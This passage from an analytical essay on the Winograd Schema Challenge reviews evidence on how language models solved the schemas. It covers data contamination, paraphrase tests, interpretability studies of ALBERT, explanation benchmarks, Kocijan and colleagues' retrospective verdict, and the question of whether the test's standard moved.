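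Their own RoBERTa, also fine-tuned on WinoGrande, got 89.7% of halves and 79.4% of pairs right. They used 136 pairs, so it got 28 halves wrong, each in a different pair. In those 28 pairs the model gave the same answer to both halves, and in the other 108 it switched correctly. A program that always ignored the special word would get no pairs right, and one that guessed at random would get about a quarter of them. The pair score is therefore better evidence than the half score that RoBERTa was using the special word most of the time.

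To look for leftover clues, Elazar and colleagues removed parts of the sentences so that nobody should be able to answer. One version deleted the candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The other kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". RoBERTa still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase, and it solved 40% of pairs in the first version and 34% in the second, where guessing would give 25%. So the collection contains clues that its writers missed. But when the researchers left out the word-association sentences, the score on the second version fell to exactly 25% while the score on the intact sentences stayed at 79%, which suggests that clues of this kind explain rather little of RoBERTa's success.

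There are too many commonsense facts for any training set to teach, so Elazar and colleagues thought a model should get them elsewhere and need fine-tuning only to learn the format. They therefore tested models without it. They replaced the pronoun with the right answer and blanked out the special word, so the model had to decide whether "the trophy is too" should end in "large" or "small". On WinoGrande, the best model solved 21% of pairs, which is below chance. They concluded that all the models performed randomly.

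That conclusion depends heavily on WinoGrande. On Davis's schemas without the word-association sentences, the best model, ALBERT, solved 55% of pairs, more than twice the chance rate. Elazar and colleagues discounted this result because of the leftover clues, but they conceded that WinoGrande's sentences may be unnatural ("I bought a steel property at the same time as my wooden property"). The WinoGrande filter had removed the questions that were easiest to solve from RoBERTa's own representations, which partly explains low scores for RoBERTa and its relatives. GPT-3 got 77.7% on WinoGrande without fine-tuning. Kocijan and colleagues, who largely accept the critique, note that it does not cover such models.

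### Memorised sentences and paraphrases

A model trained on web text may do well on the schemas because they were in its training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reports that 132 Winograd schemas were in the training data, though in a different format. An automatic check flagged 45% of the test examples as overlapping with that data, and GPT-3 did 2.6% worse on the rest. This is a small drop, but the check may have been too lenient. *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020) points out that it counted only matches of 13 words in a row, so it could miss near-copies.

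WinoGrande's questions have leaked much less. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found little overlap between them and a 100-billion-token sample of educational web text.

In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) paraphrased the questions in WinoGrande's validation set so that the blank came last. Reworded this way, the trophy schema might become "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because of the excessive size of the ___." All ten models in their main comparison did worse on the paraphrased questions. Meta's LLaMA 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%, and OPT 66B fell from 69% to 58%.

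Memorisation doesn't seem to be the main reason the models did worse on the paraphrases. LLaMA 1's training data contained 22 of the validation questions, mostly because academic papers had quoted them. The four sizes of LLaMA 1 did not do significantly better on these 22 than on the others, with p-values between 0.054 and 0.267. With so few leaked questions, the test could only have detected a large effect. I would put more weight on the results from Pythia, another family of models, which did worse on the paraphrases even though its training data contained none of the questions.

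Memorisation is a more serious concern with Davis's schemas. When Gevers and colleagues paraphrased 100 of the sentences, LLaMA 2 70B's score fell from 88% to 66%. Paraphrasing 100 WinoGrande questions whose answers had never been public lowered its score only from 79% to 70%. The larger drop on Davis's schemas is consistent with the model having seen the originals, and it probably had, since one large public training set contains 58% of them.

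A change in scoring could also explain all of these drops. For the original questions, Gevers and colleagues used Trinh and Le's partial score, which leaves out the probability of the candidate itself. With the blank at the end there are no later words to score, so they had to use the candidate's own probability. That probability had caused most of the trouble for full scoring in 2018, because it depends on how common a noun is as well as on whether it makes sense. Gevers and colleagues think the new measure is better, but they changed the wording and the scoring at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Their baseline of 66% for Google's Gemma 2 27B on the original questions also looks odd, because Google had reported 83.7%.

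The models in these tests are also old. GPT-4, which came out in 2023, got 87.5% on WinoGrande after seeing a few examples, and the best models of 2026 are far more capable than any that Gevers and colleagues tested on paraphrases.

Schemas are also not representative of pronouns in general. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) compares language models of up to 70 billion parameters with specialised pronoun-resolving systems on 11 datasets, five of which contain constructed problems like Winograd schemas. A hybrid of the two kinds of system was more accurate than either alone in most cases, on both natural text and constructed sentences. This suggests that the two kinds make different mistakes, and that scores on schemas alone would not be enough to identify them.

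### What happens inside a model

Scores can't distinguish a model that combines the facts of a situation from one that matches words. In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023), Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues therefore examined ALBERT's internal representations. They gave the model pairs of sentences, such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" and its twin ending in "available", with the pronoun blanked out. While the model processed one sentence, they replaced its representation of a single word with the one from the twin. If this pushed the model towards the other answer, that representation must have carried information used to choose between Paul and George.

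In the early layers, only swaps at the special word had much effect. In the middle layers, the information spread to other places, including the phrase "tried to call" and the comma, and then to the two names. In the last layer, information from one of the names reached the blank. The model has 64 attention heads, which move information between words, and 23 of them played a measurable part. When the researchers changed "Paul" to "They", so that "weren't" or "wasn't" revealed the answer, the information moved directly from the verb to the blank. Swapping between synonyms such as "accessible" and "available" had no significant effect.

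So when ALBERT gets a schema right, it appears to combine the special word with the rest of the sentence, and to do so differently from when grammar determines the answer. This is some evidence against the simplest kind of word matching. Yamakoshi and colleagues caution that the model could still be using shortcuts, such as a preference for "pie" over "boat" as the thing that was tasty. They also analysed only the pairs that ALBERT had solved, which made up 31.5% of the 200.

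GPT-4 solved 51% of the same pairs, and 67% when it reasoned step by step first. The paper reports 94% for people, but comparing these scores overstates the gap. On single sentences, GPT-4 got 82% right and people got 87%, and nobody who gets 87% of single sentences right can get 94% of pairs right. The human pair score presumably pools several people's answers to each sentence, which removes individual mistakes, while GPT-4 answered alone.

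## What the 2023 paper concluded and what can be said against it

Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern but not Levesque, concluded in their retrospective that the challenge had not been an adequate test of common sense. They credited five people who had raised doubts years earlier.

### The early warnings

In February 2011, before any program could do the task, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter emailed Davis and predicted that "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" would solve the schemas without addressing the problem of understanding. He liked Winograd's sentence but considered it one type of example among thousands, and he thought a prize would attract engineers looking for tricks. Two months later, Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably work out how to solve the challenge.

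When Morgenstern presented the 2012 paper, Craig Boutilier pointed out that challenges tend to get solved sooner or later. He asked whether the authors would accept a program as intelligent just because it passed this test. In 2013 Charles Ortiz, who later helped run the contest, was one of several researchers who wanted programs to explain their answers. Dan Weld argued at a workshop in 2015 that people would find a way to game any narrow test.

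Kocijan and colleagues write that all five predictions were correct, which is a little generous. Hofstadter and Weld expected methods made for the test. That describes RoBERTa fairly well, since it reached 90% only after fine-tuning on tens of thousands of similar questions, but not GPT-3, which did nearly as well without any fine-tuning. Hovy predicted a graduate student, and Vid Kocijan, the retrospective's first author, was one when he built what he and his co-authors call the first system to do much better than chance and come close to human performance. But that system was about twenty points below people and barely ahead of GPT-2, which had no training on pronoun problems.

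### The verdict and its four lessons

According to Kocijan and colleagues, the challenge was meant to be easy for people and clearly a matter of common sense, easy to grade, and an adequate test of commonsense reasoning. They think it achieved everything except the last. They found this more sobering than the defeat of human champions at chess and go, because nearly everybody can resolve a pronoun, while most people play those games badly and are no less intelligent for it.

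Kocijan and his co-authors drew four lessons. The first is a warning about proxy problems, which are tasks that researchers use as tests because they take success as a sign of some wider ability. Every test is a proxy to some extent, and this does no harm if the gap between the task and the ability is small. The designers of the challenge had assumed that a program that solved the schemas would have a reasonable amount of commonsense knowledge and could act intelligently in roughly Turing's sense. Kocijan and his co-authors now consider both assumptions false, and they apply the same caution to ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E.

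They also warn against assuming that a machine must do a task the way people do it. In one schema, Bob paid for Charlie's college education and "he" is very grateful. A reader presumably knows that paying for somebody's education is generous and the recipient is usually grateful. The designers assumed that a program would need the same knowledge and have to reason with it. Kocijan and colleagues call this a mistake, because language models resolve the pronouns very well but, in their view, have shown little evidence of consistent commonsense reasoning.

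The third lesson is that the collection has gaps in its coverage. Only one schema involves what people believe about each other's beliefs, none is about whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save many, and hardly any are about farming or knitting. Davis had noticed a related limit long before the defeat. In *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2015), he wrote that he could easily make schemas about big and small or high and low, but had found it impossible to make one that required a sophisticated understanding of shape. These gaps limit what a pass can prove, but they don't explain why the models passed. Kocijan and colleagues think it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the same models would solve schemas on the missing subjects.

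Schemas also leave out many ordinary uses of pronouns, because a schema always names both things the pronoun could refer to. In "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", "they" means the hospital staff, whom the sentence never mentions. Davis collected more of these uses in his 2022 article on pronouns. In "Jack and Otto went to the hospital, but they told them to go home", a reader has to work out that "they" means the staff and "them" means the two men. In *David Copperfield*, Mr Peggotty says "He was nowt to me now" about Steerforth, whom Dickens has not mentioned for five chapters. Davis did not test any model on these examples, so they show what the schemas omit, but not whether models get it wrong.

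The last lesson is that a test that is easy to grade may show little about ability. Programs, like people taking multiple-choice exams, can learn to do well without being good at the subject. The designers considered asking for explanations but decided against it because they saw no clear way to grade them. Kocijan and colleagues admit that if the test had required explanations, they would probably now be writing about how hard it was to grade.

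### Right answers and wrong reasons

Other researchers did test whether models could recognise a good explanation. In *WinoWhy*, Zhang, Zhao and Song (2020) paid crowd workers to write five reasons for the answer to each sentence in WSC273. To get wrong reasons that looked relevant, they took the reasons people had given for the twin sentence and generated more with GPT-2. Five workers then judged each reason, and the researchers kept those on which at least four agreed, which left 1,270 good reasons and 1,595 bad ones.

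RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande, got 87.55% of the schemas right in their tests but judged only 58.18% of the reasons correctly. A program that rejected every reason would get 55.67%, so RoBERTa judged 72 more of the 2,865 reasons correctly than that program would. Kocijan and colleagues cite this dataset and two similar ones as evidence that models often can't pick the correct explanation for a correct answer.

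The result is less damaging than it looks because of how Zhang and colleagues measured it. They joined each schema and reason into one text, took the probability that the model gave to the text, and accepted the reason if the probability was above a fixed threshold. But this probability also depends on how long the text is and how common its words are, so a bad reason in a short, ordinary sentence can get a higher probability than a good reason in a long, unusual one. GPT-2 was also at a disadvantage because it had generated many of the bad reasons and would naturally give them high probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on some of the reasons and tested them on the others, the best model scored 77.77%, though it may have done so partly by learning to recognise GPT-2's prose.

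Some of the labels were also wrong. In *WINOLOGIC*, He, Huang and colleagues (2021) looked at the reasons for thinking that the trophy is too large. Crowd workers had accepted "the brown suitcase is too large", which contradicts the answer, and "it is a game", which is irrelevant. The researchers replaced the crowd with formal logic. They wrote schemas and the knowledge each one requires as logical formulas, and used a theorem prover, a program that checks deductions, to confirm that the formulas gave the right answer. Then they translated the knowledge into English and made a false copy of each statement by changing it slightly. For a father who can't lift his son because he is too weak, the true statement is that a person who is "not strong enough" can't lift another, and the false one has "way too strong" instead.

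Six students agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time. No model scored above 58%, and always answering "false" would have scored 52% on the 518 statements that He and colleagues kept for the test.

In this experiment, He and colleagues put each statement after a sentence of the form "The he is more likely to refer to the man than the son because". They counted the model as accepting the statement if it scored this text better than a copy with the man and the son swapped. A model that was certain of the right referent would prefer the first version whatever the statement said, so it would appear to accept all the false ones. The 14 models preferred the right referent only 52% of the time on average when the statement was true, and 49% when it was false. Models of the same kinds had averaged about 65% on the plain schemas in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The odd wording seems to have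 stopped the 14 models from resolving the pronoun at all, so their scores reveal little about whether they understood the reasons.

The only language models that either study tested were GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa. There is less evidence about newer models. In *Correct-Detect* (2025), GPT-4o sometimes explained its choice of referent without being asked. On unambiguous sentences, it was right 29.5% of the time when it gave an explanation and 45.1% when it didn't. Llama 3.1 showed no significant difference. Explanations may be more common on harder sentences, and the figures don't measure the quality of the explanations. However, GPT-4 did better in the tests by Yamakoshi and colleagues when it reasoned step by step first, which would be surprising if the reasoning were unconnected to the answer.

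### Whether the models lack common sense

A model may have common sense even if passing a test doesn't prove it. In their second lesson, Kocijan and colleagues claim only that there is little evidence that models have it. Elsewhere they write that the UNICORN model reached 91% on WinoGrande "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning", a stronger claim that needs evidence from outside the schemas.

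As evidence, they list failures of AI systems. Speech transcription turns sensible remarks into gibberish, vision systems produce physically impossible interpretations, and robots understand little of their surroundings. None of these systems had passed the Winograd Schema Challenge, so their mistakes aren't evidence about whether the systems that passed have common sense. The list also includes language models that give nonsensical answers, but here the authors rely on tests that Gary Marcus and Davis published in 2020. GPT-3 failed one example that dated from 1972. Later versions of the retrospective mention ChatGPT, but its evidence about language models comes mostly from GPT-3 and earlier, so it shouldn't be read as a description of the models of 2026.

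They also lean on the critique by Elazar and colleagues, although, as they concede, it does not cover models like GPT-3.

The case against the test itself is much stronger, and RoBERTa is sufficient evidence for it, whatever one thinks of GPT-3 and its successors. RoBERTa fills in blanks, and researchers have to fine-tune it for almost any other job. Kocijan and colleagues point out that such a model might "know" that small objects fit into large containers when it resolves a pronoun, but be unable to use that fact for anything else. A test that RoBERTa can pass doesn't require the broad common sense that Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern were looking for.

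In 2022 Davis wrote that the models succeed on schemas by using patterns of word associations "as proxies for this kind of underlying knowledge", while people draw on a deep knowledge of the world. He offered no experiment to support this, and the distinction is hard to apply without saying what knowledge would do that associations can't. The retrospective contains a usable answer, which is that the facts about what fits into what are the same whether somebody is reading about a trophy, planning how to load a van or programming a robot to do it, and they even help in fitting an article into a word limit. On this view, a model has the knowledge if it can use it across all these tasks. Researchers can test that directly, though the test is fairer to a general-purpose model than to RoBERTa.

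Yamakoshi and colleagues come closer to treating success on the schemas as understanding. When a model switches its answer correctly between twins, and the experimenters have ruled out other explanations, they are willing to say it behaves "as if it has a situation model", an internal picture of who is doing what and why. They distinguish this from the stronger claim that the model builds the same kind of picture as a person, and they leave open whether the pathways they found inside ALBERT amount to a real situation model. A column in Quanta Magazine (2021) was more sceptical. By then models had scored about 97% on one set of schemas, roughly the same as people, but the column concluded that this did not necessarily mean humanlike understanding, because the schemas had not really been Google-proof.

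In *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), the philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun accept that the models lack common sense, but they think flaws in the schemas only partly explain why the test failed to reveal this. They trace the test to an old view of the mind, associated with symbolic AI, in which understanding a sentence depends on consulting a store of knowledge about the world. They argue that without this view, resolving a pronoun shows only competence with language. They conclude that no language-based test is likely to reveal much about common sense or intelligence.

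Browning and LeCun's claim seems too strong. We routinely learn what people know about the world by asking them questions, and a good examiner can vary the questions until memorised phrases stop helping. Browning and LeCun would need to explain why this should never work on a machine. If they are right, though, the longer and more open questions that Kocijan and colleagues mainly propose won't work either.

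### Did the standard move?

A sceptic could say that the designers set a test, watched machines pass it and then announced that it hadn't been a good test. Davis's 2015 note makes this charge hard to dismiss. He most feared a program that could solve halves of Winograd schemas and nothing else, which he called useless and uninteresting. If a program did well by methods that also worked on other hard pronouns, he would have no reservations about giving it the prize, even if it was entirely statistical, though he would be disappointed. He thought this extremely unlikely, and added that if statistics could do it, "I would be ready to believe that they suffice for intelligence generally."

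Davis even joked about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, complaining that they had "moved the goalposts", but he was imagining a different case, in which somebody lists nearly all the possible schemas and writes a separate method for each. He did not think such a complaint would deserve much attention, because that winner would have contributed nothing to AI. This reason does not apply to language models, which have clearly contributed to AI.

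In the same note, Davis opposed adding explanations to the test. He argued that they would require subjective marking, make extra work for the designers, and go against Turing's principle of judging a machine by what it can do. People would also struggle to give them. If asked why a sack of potatoes on top of a bag of flour had to be moved first, most people would say that it was on top, so of course it had to be. Davis thought a program could fake such an explanation more easily than it could find the answer. The bad labels that He and colleagues found in WinoWhy suggest that Davis was right about the difficulty of explaining.

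He preferred to mix the schemas with an equal number of hard pronouns from natural text. A program using a trick that worked only on schemas would then score at most 75%, by getting all the schemas right and guessing half of the other pronouns correctly, so he suggested a pass mark of about 85%. RoBERTa would probably have passed. Kocijan and colleagues list its scores as 90.1% on WSC273 and 87.5% on a set of PDPs, the pronoun problems from real text, which average nearly 89%.

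Davis said that a program that passed this mixed test would presumably have a good working solution to hard pronoun resolution. Later work supports that only in part. In *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, Porada and Cheung (2024) tested the assumption that a system that beats another on schemas will also beat it on pronouns in ordinary text. They compared language models, mainly from Meta's Llama family, with Maverick, a system trained specifically to track who or what a text refers to. Systems like Maverick do relatively poorly on schemas, but Maverick was more accurate than the language models on certain pronouns from natural text that people generally consider easier. This held across different genres and labelling rules. So success on schemas doesn't guarantee success on all other pronouns, although a mistake on an easy pronoun need not come from a lack of common sense.

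The reply to the sceptic is that Kocijan and colleagues are open about the change. They say that the assumption behind the test was wrong, and researchers should be able to say so when they learn something. They learned that a program trained on text can get nearly all the schemas right. They could have concluded that the test was too weak, or that statistical methods were more powerful than they had believed, as Davis had been ready to do in 2015. Both can be true, and the second deserved more attention than the retrospective gives it.

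### The tests they proposed instead

Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any large set of short questions of one kind can test common sense, because somebody can always build a similar set and train a model on it. They suggest giving a program a long document and open questions to answer in its own words, or explaining a new task and seeing whether the program can do it. An examiner could also question the program interactively. They advise asking about concrete things, because they think an AI system is more likely to make mistakes about a pot knocked off a counter than about whether machines can be conscious.

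Tests that allowed free-form answers were rare at the time. Only one of the 48 tasks labelled as common sense in BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, allowed them. None of the other 56 text benchmarks in a list that Davis maintains did.

By 2026 people routinely give language models both kinds of work, asking them about long documents and setting them new tasks in plain English. That is a large change from the systems the retrospective describes, but it doesn't amount to passing the proposed tests, because Kocijan and colleagues wrote no questions, set no pass mark, and accepted that free-form answers would be hard to grade automatically. Judging by the titles in his own list, *Surveys and commentary*, which runs to May 2025, Davis has not published a revised verdict on the challenge. Since the retrospective, he has written about mathematical word problems and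 about AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms.
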